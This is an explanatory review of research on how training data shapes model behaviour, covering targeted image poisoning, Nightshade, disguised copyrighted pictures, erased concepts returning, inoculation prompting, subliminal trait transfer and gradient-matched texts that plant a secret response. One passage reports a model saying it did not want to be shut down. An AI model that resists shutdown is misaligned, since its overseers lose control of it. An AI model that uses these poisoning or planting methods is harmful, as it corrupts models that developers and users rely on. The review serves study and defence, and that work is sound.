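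Targeted poisoning attacks succeed much more often on some targets than on others. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on clean data and recorded how consistently the networks classified each test picture correctly during training. An attack called gradient matching succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the 50 airplane pictures with the most consistent record, and 94 per cent of the time on the 50 with the least consistent.

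A clean network gets some pictures in the second group wrong anyway. But in a smaller test, which tried to get airplanes classified as birds, the less consistent pictures were all ones that the clean network ended up classifying correctly with over 98 per cent confidence. The gap remained, with a success rate of 91 per cent on these pictures and 47 per cent on the most consistent ones. A network can therefore classify a picture with very high confidence even when a few neighbours could easily change its answer.

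Consistency predicts success less well outside the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen targets from one class, its correlation with success was −0.14 for gradient matching and −0.51 for pictures that surround the target. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, gradient matching instead succeeded least often on the least consistent pictures. Xu and colleagues attribute this to networks that had not learned the classes well enough.

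Other kinds of poisoning also make pictures similar in features but not in pixels. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) examined attacks that add a small trigger pattern to pictures and give them a wrong label. When 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training data was poisoned, pictures with the trigger had features close to those of the wrong class, although their pixels were almost indistinguishable from those of clean pictures of their own class.

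### From dogs to puppies in Nightshade

Text-to-image models generate a picture from a written prompt. Most are diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise added to captioned training pictures. To create a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by an embedding of the prompt.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, applied clean-label poisoning to these models. They proposed it as a tool to deter companies from training on artists' work without permission. A Nightshade picture might look like a dog and have a caption about a dog, but have internal features like a cat's. After training on enough of these pictures, the model draws a cat when someone asks for a dog.

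A small number of pictures is enough because few training pictures concern any one subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, only about 0.1 per cent of captions mention "dog", and more than 92 per cent of nouns each appear in less than 0.04 per cent of captions.

The poisoning also damaged pictures for words that the poisoned captions did not target. Shan and colleagues continued training Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used model, on 100,000 ordinary pictures together with poisoned ones. They then prompted it for other subjects and used an automatic classifier to check whether each picture showed what the prompt named. The table gives the share of pictures that failed this check, by the distance between the targeted word and the word in the prompt in the model's text embedding.

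| Distance from the poisoned word | Average number of words tested | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Clean models failed this check up to 8 per cent of the time, so the last row shows no detectable effect. The far more numerous distant words act as a control. The same model, trained on the same poisoned pictures, still drew those subjects correctly, so the spread is not general damage from the extra training. The spread also reaches beyond synonyms. Shan and colleagues set the limit for related meanings at 4.8, based on measured distances between synonyms, but 300 poisoned pictures still spoiled over half the results at distances of 6 to 9.

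Clean neighbours have the opposite effect. In a model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed to corrupt a subject rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of that subject and related ones. On average, poisoned pictures equal to 2 per cent of that clean data were enough. Further training on clean pictures of other subjects did less to undo the damage. A model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84 per cent of the time after training on 200,000 more random clean ones.

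Distance in the text embedding does not explain every case. Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" and found that the model also drew the wrong thing when asked for a dragon or for a painting by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, although neither prompt is close to "fantasy art" in the embedding. Requests for Van Gogh's style still worked. A likely reason for the spread is that images and captions in the training data often associate dragons and Whelan's paintings with fantasy art. The evidence is a few example pictures, with no measured rate, so it shows that such spread can happen but not how common it is.

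Poisoning many subjects at once had a much larger effect. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 randomly chosen nouns with 100 pictures each, the model also drew much worse pictures for prompts that nobody had targeted, such as "a person" or "seashell". A score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, where random noise scores 0.20. Judging by the table, short-range effects may be a simpler explanation than a weak effect of each poisoned word on all the others. About 18 of every 2,000 words lie within a distance of 6 of a given word. With 250 poisoned words, a typical word would therefore have about two of them within that distance and about nine within a distance of 9, so short-range effects could cover most of the vocabulary. Shan and colleagues suggest that damage to the layers that connect words with parts of the picture could also be the cause, but they leave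 the question open.

### Pictures that hide another picture

Neighbours in image features can also help a model reproduce a target. Stable Diffusion and similar models are latent diffusion models. A separate encoder compresses each training picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called its latent representation, and the diffusion model trains on that grid instead of on the pixels. When the model creates a picture, a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

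The encoder stays fixed while the diffusion model trains, so two pictures with the same latent representation and the same caption produce identical gradients. Training on one is the same as training on the other, even if they look different to people. In *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed that pictures that look very different can have closely matching latent representations. They call a picture a disguise if it resembles a harmless picture but its latent representation lies close to that of a picture standing in for a copyrighted one.

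Their main test used textual inversion, a technique that learns an embedding for a new word from a few pictures without changing the model. When they trained it only on disguises, the new word produced what the disguises hid:

- four photographs of a water bottle led to pictures with a letter "A" that was not visible in them;
- three sketches of houses on blurred backgrounds led to Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*;
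- three watercolours led to pictures in the style of his *Starry Night*.

The blurred backgrounds came from the paintings and kept their colours, which alone might have led the model to produce sunflowers. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained a model on the same sketches and backgrounds without the hidden information, and it produced no sunflowers. The disguise still needed the colours, because it failed on a white background. Randomly mirroring the training pictures, a common way to add variety, also weakened the harder disguises unless they were designed to allow for it.

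Textual inversion shows what information the disguises carry, but it provides limited evidence about training. The model had already learned from 400 million web pictures, which almost certainly included *Sunflowers*, and the disguises only had to lead it to something it could already draw. Two further experiments did change the model's parameters. In one, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on disguised pictures of subjects such as a particular dog, and the model drew the hidden subjects. However, these disguises looked like noisy versions of the originals, and Lu and colleagues do not report the effect of training on the noisy versions alone.

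The other experiment is more persuasive. Lu and colleagues trained a model of human faces on 1,000 ordinary portraits and 100 disguises, which were five portraits repeated 20 times each. The disguises hid a red letter "A" that people could not see. Three of the 20 faces the model then generated showed the letter, which would be very unlikely by chance. But the disguises made up one in 11 of the training pictures, and the paper leaves open how many would be needed in web-scale training data.

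As with the disguised texts that Liu and colleagues built, nobody could have made these pictures without the originals.

### Finding a disguise and defining access

Lu and colleagues propose a two-step search for disguised copies of a copyrighted picture in the training data. They first compare the picture's latent representation with those of all the training pictures, then pass each close match through the encoder and decoder. An ordinary picture comes out nearly unchanged, but a disguised copy comes out looking like the copyrighted picture.

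With the originals, the first step alone found every disguise in Lu and colleagues' tests without a false alarm. Without them, an inspector can only look for pictures that change a lot in the second step. This worked well for the paintings, with two false alarms among 100 ordinary pictures, and for the styles, with none. For the hidden letter, which changes only a small part of the picture, there were 42. These rates are probably optimistic, because Lu and colleagues set each threshold using the same three or four disguises they then tested. They also tried to make a disguise that would pass the second step unchanged, but it no longer taught the model the hidden letter.

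Lu and colleagues base their legal argument on United States law, under which a copyright claim requires both access to the work and substantial similarity in the result. People usually establish access by finding the picture in the training data, but a visual search would miss a disguised copy. Lu and colleagues therefore propose a broader concept called acknowledgment. A training picture acknowledges a copyrighted one if their latent representations are similar, even if the pictures look different.

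This would cover disguises, but similarity alone does not show that anyone used the original. If two photographers independently took similar pictures of the same landmark, the pictures could have similar latent representations. The second step would not help, because it tests for pictures that look different after decoding, and neither photograph is disguised. The result would also depend on the encoder and the threshold, which Lu and colleagues set separately for each task. Acknowledgment is therefore more useful as a reason to investigate a picture's origin than as proof of access.

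### Erased concepts that return

Developers sometimes try to make a text-to-image model forget a concept, such as a person's face or a copyrighted character. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that ordinary fine-tuning on other pictures can bring the concept back. They call this concept resurgence, and it is the image counterpart of the relearning seen in language models.

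They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods, then fine-tuned the model on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. In a second test, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on subjects such as trout, bees, roses and oak trees. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an automatic classifier recognised the erased person or object.

| Erasure method | Celebrities: after erasure | After fine-tuning | Objects: after erasure | After fine-tuning |
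|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Some of these methods had not fully erased the concept at first, so EraseDiff gives the clearest evidence that it returned. Pictures of ten other people don't show what one actor's face looks like, so its return, like that of the invented book titles, suggests that training reactivated what the model had already learned rather than teaching it something new.

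These results give less support to the idea that resemblance caused the erased concepts to return. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the fine-tuning pictures as "seemingly unrelated", but pictures of celebrities are close in topic to pictures of other celebrities. Trout and oak trees are less closely related to cars, yet with several erasure methods the erased objects returned just as easily. Unlike the Harry Potter tests, these experiments do not compare closer and more distant pictures for the same erased concept. The fine-tuning pictures were also AI-generated. If the original Stable Diffusion made them, training on its output could have pulled the edited model back towards the original, whatever the pictures showed.

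The erasure method made the largest difference. UCE was the most stable. It directly rewrites the weights that connect words with the picture, so that a celebrity's name leads to a general idea such as "a person". Methods that erase by fine-tuning were much easier to reverse. MACE combines the two approaches and fell in between on celebrities. On violent and hateful pictures, UCE's rate changed little after fine-tuning, from 65 to 67 per cent, but only because UCE had removed so little in the first place.

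Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence clearly worse for ESD but not for the other six methods. In another test, just 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to bring back some of the ten celebrities that MACE had erased. On fewer than 1 per cent of prompts, the model produced an erased object when asked for something else, such as a car instead of an airplane.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, using a simplified linear diffusion model. They argue that a concept returns when the gradients of the new pictures overlap with the directions in which the model had stored it. This fits the first-order formula, but their model does not establish it. Let *P* be the projection onto the erased directions, and α the weight that the picture keeps when the developer adds noise to it. If the erasure was complete, the gradient of the loss *L* in those directions is

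*P*∇*L* = −2√(1 − α) *P*

The right-hand side does not depend on the fine-tuning pictures. In this model, pictures of celebrities, trout or random patterns would all give the same initial gradient in the erased directions, so the calculation cannot show that resemblance matters.

Work on classifiers suggests that erasure may break a model's link to a concept without removing the concept. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, found that after several methods had unlearned a class, the network no longer labelled its pictures correctly, but they still formed a cluster in the network's features. A few of the forgotten pictures were enough to restore the label. This test used the forgotten pictures themselves, so it is not evidence about neighbours. However, they also found that unlearning did the most damage to retained pictures whose features were closest to the forgotten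 class.

### Which space makes a neighbour

The experiments use different measures of closeness, and two pictures can be neighbours by one and far apart by another.

| Case | Where the training example is close to the target | Where it can be far from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a frozen extractor | Features from the extractor | Pixels |
| Classifier that trains throughout | Gradients | Pixels and late-stage features |
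| Nightshade's spread to other words | Text embedding, and probably shared picture content | Text embedding, in the case of Michael Whelan |
| Disguised pictures | Latent representation | Pixels |
| Erased concepts that return | Not established | Specific subject |

In the first and fourth cases, part of the system stays frozen during training. The part that learns receives only the frozen part's output, so the similarity of those outputs determines which examples affect each other. Researchers can measure this similarity before training begins. When every layer trains, no single layer's output determines this, and two pictures that match at one layer can still differ at another. The relevant measure is then gradient similarity, which has to be recalculated as the network changes. For concept resurgence, a researcher could compare the gradients of the fine-tuning pictures with those of the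 erased concept, then check whether the pictures with the most similar gradients bring the concept back fastest.

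## How well embedding similarity predicts influence

Calculating gradients for a large training set is expensive, and the results change as the model learns. Researchers who want to find a target's neighbours therefore often compare embeddings instead. They assume that the closer a training example is to the target in an embedding, the more it changes the model's behaviour on the target. This is only true if:

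- the embedding reflects the features that the model itself uses;
- examples with nearby embeddings have similar gradients;
- the right answers to nearby examples agree.

A classifier with two classes and a frozen feature extractor shows how much depends on these conditions. Let *h* be an example's list of features, *p* the probability that the classifier gives to class 1, and *y* the correct label, 1 or 0. The gradients of the target *t* and a training example *n* then have the dot product

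∇ℓ(*t*) · ∇ℓ(*n*) = (*p*ₜ − *y*ₜ) (*p*ₙ − *y*ₙ) (*h*ₜ · *h*ₙ)

A positive result means a small training step on *n* lowers the loss on *t*. Embedding similarity affects only the last factor. Suppose the target's label is 1 and the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that every feature list has Euclidean length 1, so the dot product of two lists is their cosine similarity.

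| Training example | Cosine similarity to the target | Label | Probability of class 1 | Dot product of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, not yet learned | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Close, already learned | 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0045 |
| Close, opposite label | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.225 |
| Distant, badly wrong | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.135 |

The distant example helps the target 30 times as much as the close one that the classifier has already learned. Ranking by cosine similarity would put these two in the wrong order, and it would not separate the close example that helps from the close one that harms. These errors occur even with the classifier's own embedding. An embedding from a different model may also leave out features the classifier uses.

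*Select or Project?* (2026) describes a simple check on whether examples close in meaning also have close gradients. The check is based on the idea that a paraphrase should change a model in much the same way as its original, so the paraphrase's gradient should be closer to the original's than to those of other training examples. A measure that fails this check cannot rank influence reliably, but passing it shows only that the measure works for very close neighbours.

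### Shared words and estimated influence

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, compared rankings of training documents by similarity and by influence. They measured similarity with BM25, a standard search-engine scoring rule that uses shared words rather than embeddings. BM25 adds up the words that a document shares with a query, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the document's length.

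Six language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 100 prompts written with the help of Google's Gemini. For each prompt and completion, the study ranked 100,000 training documents, once by BM25 and once by estimated influence on the model's loss. The influence estimate compares the gradients of the document and the completion after correcting for the curvature of the loss. The table gives the results for OLMo2-1B.

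| Documents | Share found | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 by shared words, also in the top 100 by influence | 11% | 0.1% |
| Top 100 by shared words, in the top 1,000 by influence | 34% | 1% |
| Top 100 by influence, in the top 1,000 by shared words | 28% | 1% |
| Top 100 by shared words, in the top 20,000 by influence | about 80% | 20% |
| Top 100 by influence, in the top 20,000 by shared words | about 65% | 20% |

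The BM25 and estimated influence rankings agreed far more often than they would by chance, but most of the top 100 documents in one were missing from the top 100 in the other. Agreement varied by prompt, from almost complete to none. For a prompt about opening locked doors, BM25 ranked a document about Scrum, a project management method, third, while the influence estimate ranked it 9,772nd.

A document that shares many rare words with the completion usually ranks fairly high by influence, but a highly influential document may share few words with it.

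Both rankings are indirect evidence. Anders and colleagues did not retrain any model without the documents, so they cannot confirm that the influence estimates are right. They also ignored the sign of the influence, so a document that makes the completion less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely.

The two top-100 lists shared only 1 per cent of their documents when influence was estimated from gradients alone, compared with 11 per cent after the correction for curvature. Anders and colleagues conclude that better estimates of influence agree more with similarity. The overlap may also have grown partly because both rankings make a similar adjustment, since the correction gives less weight to directions that many documents share and BM25 gives less weight to common words.

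### Embeddings compared with gradients

Anders and colleagues left embeddings for future work, and studies that include them give mixed results. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, compares gradients with the model's own representation, meaning the activity inside the network as it processes a text. In one test, which also compares these methods with content filters such as Llama Guard, similarity in Llama-3.1-8B's representation scored 0.989 on a uniform dataset and 0.585 on a mixed one, while gradient similarity scored 0.567 and 0.442. Representation similarity also did better than gradient similarity at choosing fine-tuning data for some tasks, but the ranking of the methods changed from task to task.

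Word overlap has a similarly uneven record. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a word-overlap score, beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), researchers fine-tuned a model on facts it did not know, then looked for the training sentences it had learned each fact from. BM25 found them more reliably than either gradients or embeddings.

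Part of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks define success. Many check whether a method finds documents that state a fact or belong to a known category. But training on a document that states a fact changes little if the model has already learned that fact elsewhere, so a method can lose points for correctly ranking the document's influence as low.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining for a fairer test. They removed every sentence with a certain property from a training set, such as a grammatical construction or a statement of a particular fact, then trained one model on the full set and another on what remained. If only the first model handled the property correctly, it must have learned the property from the removed sentences, and a good method should rank those sentences highly. On average, the sentences with the highest influence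 scores were relevant, but they did not always have the property. Results varied with the property, the model and the method. A low rank for a sentence that states a fact can therefore mean either that the model learned the fact indirectly or that the estimate is wrong.

The arithmetic problems that weakened refusals are a clearer case of embeddings failing to predict influence. Fine-tuning on the problems closest to harmful text by embedding weakened refusals less than fine-tuning on the farthest ones.

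### Fine-tuning on invented facts

*Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* measures influence directly, by training on one example and testing on others. In its experiment with handwritten digits, a small image network learned most from similar pictures, as is usually assumed, but the results for Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, did not fit that assumption.

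The researchers made up words such as "klarbu", "pimjon" and "greev", so that Phi-3 could not already know any facts about them. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on short statements using these words and measured how the loss changed on related statements. One copy learned that a klarbu is a pimjon and that all pimjons have a greev. This barely changed the probability of the sentence "a klarbu has a greev", or of the sentence that denies it. After training on the separate statements "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", the model was equally likely to produce "A is bigger than C" and "C is bigger than A".

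Relevant statements had no more effect than irrelevant ones, and the choice of invented words changed the results considerably. More similar statements often had no larger effect, even when the training and test statements were the same. The model did better when the researchers put the facts in its prompt instead of training on them, which shows that it could use at least some of the relations between the statements. The researchers conclude that influence in fine-tuning depends strongly on words and weakly on meaning.

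This is weaker evidence against embeddings than it seems. Most of the test statements share nearly all their words, and a text embedding might also place "A is bigger than C" very close to "C is bigger than A". It would then predict the influence correctly, though neither the embedding nor the influence would reflect the difference in meaning. Each copy also trained on very little text at a very low learning rate, whereas the models that learned to solve reworded test questions had trained on hundreds or thousands of examples.

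### Sentence form and topic in relearning

Studies of unlearned models give stronger evidence about which kind of resemblance matters. In the BLUR tests described earlier, fine-tuning on text about Harry Potter brought back more unlearned answers than fine-tuning on Lorem Ipsum or text about magic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two problems with these comparisons. The sets of text differed in size, so one pass over a larger set meant more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the outcome depended on when the model was tested.

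Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the best score at any step. Most of the advantage of closely related text then disappeared. For Harry Potter, even Lorem Ipsum brought back about as much as the other texts. This protocol has its own weakness, because taking the best of several noisy scores tends to favour the set whose scores fluctuate most. Still, it shows that the Harry Potter results give much less support to topical relevance than they had seemed to.

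To separate form from topic, they used TOFU, the benchmark about fictional authors. They took a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned about 200 authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The targets were questions that ask for these authors' full names. They then fine-tuned the model either on other questions about the same authors or on name questions about different authors. As a measure of shared form, they used

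Sim(*s*₁, *s*₂) = 1 − *d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) / max(|*s*₁|, |*s*₂|)

where *d* is the edit distance and |*s*| a text's length, both in characters.

| Text | Example question | Example answer | Average similarity to the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date? | Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti | – |
| Same topic | In which city was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | Kuwait City | 0.23 |
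| Same form | What is the full name of the author born in Taipei on a given date? | Hsiao Yun-Hwa | 0.45 |

With all three unlearning methods, text of the same form brought back more names than text on the same topic. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, text on the same topic brought back none, although questions like the one in the table contain the missing name. Text of the same form brought back names after a few steps without mentioning the authors whose names it restored. As with the missing book titles, the model must have kept the names through unlearning.

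Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the answers. An answer to a name question starts with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and ends with the name. Unlearning suppressed the phrase more than the name, so once further training restores the phrase, the name can follow, much as "Mark" followed "Anthony" in the experiment with lists of names.

In the unlearned model, text of the same form as the targets was also closer to them than text on the same topic, in both gradients and hidden states (the network's internal activations). An external embedding that groups texts by subject would probably have placed the same-topic text closer.

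Another experiment supports form as the cause. Before unlearning, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword the target questions in many different ways, which lowered their average similarity to the same-form text from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on these versions, the names no longer returned.

TOFU is a favourable case for this explanation because its questions follow rigid templates. The character measure is also crude for ordinary text, since any two texts in the Latin alphabet share some characters. Yoon and colleagues use it to explain the BLUR results, but passages about Harry Potter scored 0.189 against the targets and Lorem Ipsum scored 0.182, a difference too small to explain much.

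Larger models may depend more on meaning. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes influence estimates for models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one case, a model had said it did not want to be shut down. The most influential texts for the smallest model shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise irrelevant, while those for the largest were about survival instinct or humanlike emotions in AI. The influence of English texts on Korean and Turkish translations of the same exchange also grew with model size. These are estimates for selected examples, but they agree with what Kazdan and colleagues later found for translations. Phi-3 and the models that Yoon and colleagues used have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the largest models may not share their dependence on wording and form.

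### Hidden states and behaviour that returns

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared a text embedding with a model's hidden states as predictors of when a trained behaviour returns. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. Every training example began with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This technique, called inoculation prompting, ties the bad behaviour to the instruction, so the model mostly behaves well without it. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no instruction and 48.1 per cent of the time with the original one.

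Other instructions also brought the behaviour back, to different degrees. Kwon and colleagues tried to predict these differences with two measures. The first was the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of each new instruction and the original one. The second compared the model's hidden state under each new instruction, just before it began to answer, with the average hidden state on the training examples. They repeated the experiment with a harmless behaviour, writing in capital letters, which they had tied to the instruction "You always capitalize your responses." The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how often the behaviour returned.

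| Behaviour and model size | Text embedding | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Misaligned answers, 14 billion | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion | −0.19 | 0.92 |

The text embedding probably did badly on capital letters because some of the new instructions forbade them. These instructions are worded much like the original but mean the opposite.

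The comparison favours hidden states in some respects. Kwon and colleagues took them from the fine-tuned model, so a developer could not calculate them before training. They also chose the network layer with the highest correlation for each case. The experiment also compares test prompts with the context of past training, while the assumption about embeddings is about which examples will have an effect if a model trains on them. The results show that similar hidden states correlate with similar behaviour, but do not establish the cause.

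### Nearly blank images that score as close

Embeddings can also put an image near a target when the two have nothing visible in common. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started with a blank white picture and randomly changed one colour value at a time, keeping each change that moved the picture's embedding closer to a chosen target. After 50,000 attempts, they had altered less than 1 per cent of the values on average, and the result looked like a white page with a few coloured dots.

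The experiment used two encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into embeddings. OpenCLIP embeds pictures and captions in the same space, so its targets were captions such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". DINOv3 handles only pictures, so each of its targets was the average embedding of 50 photographs of one class.

| Average cosine similarity to the target | OpenCLIP | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
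| Blank picture | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Picture with dots | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Real photographs | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Dotted pictures closer to their own target than to any of 999 others | 94.1% | 85.8% |

Gupta and colleagues found a failure of the embedding, but they did not measure influence because they did not train a model on the dotted pictures. The effect of training would depend on the model. Dotted pictures made for one encoder worked poorly on the other, so a network with different features would probably learn little about spaniels from them. But a classifier that uses DINOv3 as its frozen extractor receives only the embedding, so training it on a dotted picture could change its answers on real spaniels, just as training on the altered dog photograph changed the answer on a fish.

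Language models provide measured cases of similarity with little influence, such as the close non-duplicates that hardly changed scores on MuSR and MBPP.

### Traits that pass through number sequences

Influence can also occur between texts that look unrelated. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that never mentions that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher, to love an animal such as cats or wolves, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only the continuations that contained nothing but numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of these without the animal instruction.

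After training on rows of numbers generated by a teacher model, the student named the teacher's favourite animal much more often when asked for its own. For wolves, the rate rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent. A text embedding would not place a row of numbers close to a question about animals.

The training and test examples did share Qwen's standard opening instruction, which gives the model's name and maker. When Nief and colleagues left this instruction out of the test, the student that had named wolves 50.4 per cent of the time did so only 12.9 per cent of the time. For cats and eagles, they switched off the effects of fine-tuning everywhere except at the word "Qwen", and most of the preference remained. The model had apparently attached the preference to a word that appeared in every training example. Comparing only the number sequences with the animal questions would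 miss this link.

The effect also depended on LoRA, which adds matrices whose rank limits how many independent directions the change to the model can take. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when all the model's parameters were trained. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA.

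*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes other researchers who also found the effect only with low-rank training but interpreted this as part of the mechanism. It also mentions evidence that ordinary language, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between models with different architectures. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether those results depend on LoRA.

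It is also unclear why training on the number sequences changes the student's answer about animals. One proposal is that tokens are entangled, so making certain numbers more likely also makes an animal's name more likely. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns to reproduce a shift that the instruction causes in the teacher's internal activity. Under either proposal, the gradient of the number sequences would overlap with the gradient of the animal answer even though the texts are unrelated.

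Transfer between traits does reflect similarity in meaning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports measurements for 30 traits. Some traits passed on much more strongly than others, but transfer between different traits formed consistent clusters of related traits.

Ordinary data can have a similar effect if someone selects it for that purpose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with Tulu 2.5, a public collection of paired answers in which one is marked as better. The researchers scored each pair by how much an instruction to show a trait, such as flattering the user, increased a model's preference for the answer marked as better. They used these scores to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Training on the selected pairs made several other models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on random pairs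 did. Because the method tests how a model responds to each pair, it can find effects that a search for flattering text would miss.

### A learned sequence that is absent from the data

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, deliberately created influence without shared text so that a dataset's owner could tell whether someone else had trained a model on it. Their target was a secret prompt of random tokens followed by a short random response. They constructed training texts that did not contain this sequence but whose gradients aligned as closely as possible with the gradient for the secret response.

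They then trained new models from scratch, with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on data in which these texts made up less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens. After training, they gave the largest model four secret prompts and checked whether the right response tokens were among its most likely predictions. The probability of getting such a good match by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The model's benchmark scores did not change noticeably, and it did not give the secret response to other random prompts.

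Tokens that the texts shared with the secret might have caused some of the effect. To check this, Bouaziz and colleagues made other texts that directly paired prompt tokens with response tokens. In a 360-million-parameter model, the best match these texts produced had a 10⁻⁴ probability of occurring by chance, compared with 10⁻¹⁴ for the texts matched by gradient.

The result also shows that gradient similarity can carry over between models. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the gradients in one trained model, but the models that learned the secret started from different random parameters. Texts made with a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes. All the models had the same tokenizer and closely related architectures and training data, so the texts might not work on a very different model.

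A random sequence is an unusually easy target because most ordinary training text is unrelated to it and unlikely to counteract the planted texts. Changing a model's answer to a common question might take far more data. The planted texts also looked like gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality.

### What each measure catches, misses and costs

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) groups measures by whether they use shared words, external embeddings, the model's own representations, or gradients. The table compares them on the cases described so far.

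| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared strings or words, such as BM25 | Copies, near-copies, quotations and common templates | Most rewordings and translations; influence between unrelated texts | Very low; fast enough to search trillions of tokens while a user waits |
| External embedding | Rewordings and texts on the same subject | Shared form across subjects; opposite meanings or labels; features that only the trained model uses | One run of a separate, often small, network per example; the results serve for any model |
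| The model's own representation | Examples that the model processes in similar ways, even if the wording differs | Differences in the correct answer; how much the model still has to learn | One run of the model per example, repeated when the model changes |
| Gradient | The direction of a small training step, including the effects of labels, answer format and hidden links between texts | Changes over long training; overlap between neighbours | A run forwards and backwards through the model per example, plus storage |

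*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) says representations are attractive mainly because they require less gradient calculation. However, they measure how similar examples are, not how training on one affects the model's behaviour on another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a model's own representation to find training examples similar to its output, but states that it makes no claim about their influence.

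Comparing gradients also involves choices. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that *LESS* uses cosine similarity to keep an answer's length from dominating the score, but this also discards the gradient's size.

Gradient scores take much more computation when researchers add the correction for curvature. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 older V100 chips to do this for one prompt and 100,000 documents. Scaled up in proportion, 1,000 prompts and a billion documents would take about 2,000 days on 1,024 newer H200 chips, not the 20 days they estimate. Compression makes simpler gradient scores more practical. Reddy and colleagues store 64 numbers per layer for each document, compared with 1,024 in an uncompressed version of the same summary.

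Anders and colleagues suggest finding candidates with a word search, which takes little compute, and then ranking them with an influence estimate. They tested how well each measure could tell the other's top 100 documents from random ones. The influence estimate was higher for a document from the word search than for a random one 83 per cent of the time. The word score was higher for an influential document than for a random one only 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A search that starts with shared words would therefore discard many influential documents before the more accurate measure could score them.

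## What this means for cleaning training data and resisting poisoning

Developers usually clean training data by comparing wording or embeddings, because both methods scale to billions of documents. But resemblance only roughly predicts how much an example influences the model, so these filters can leave influential examples in the data and remove useful ones.

### Finding copies

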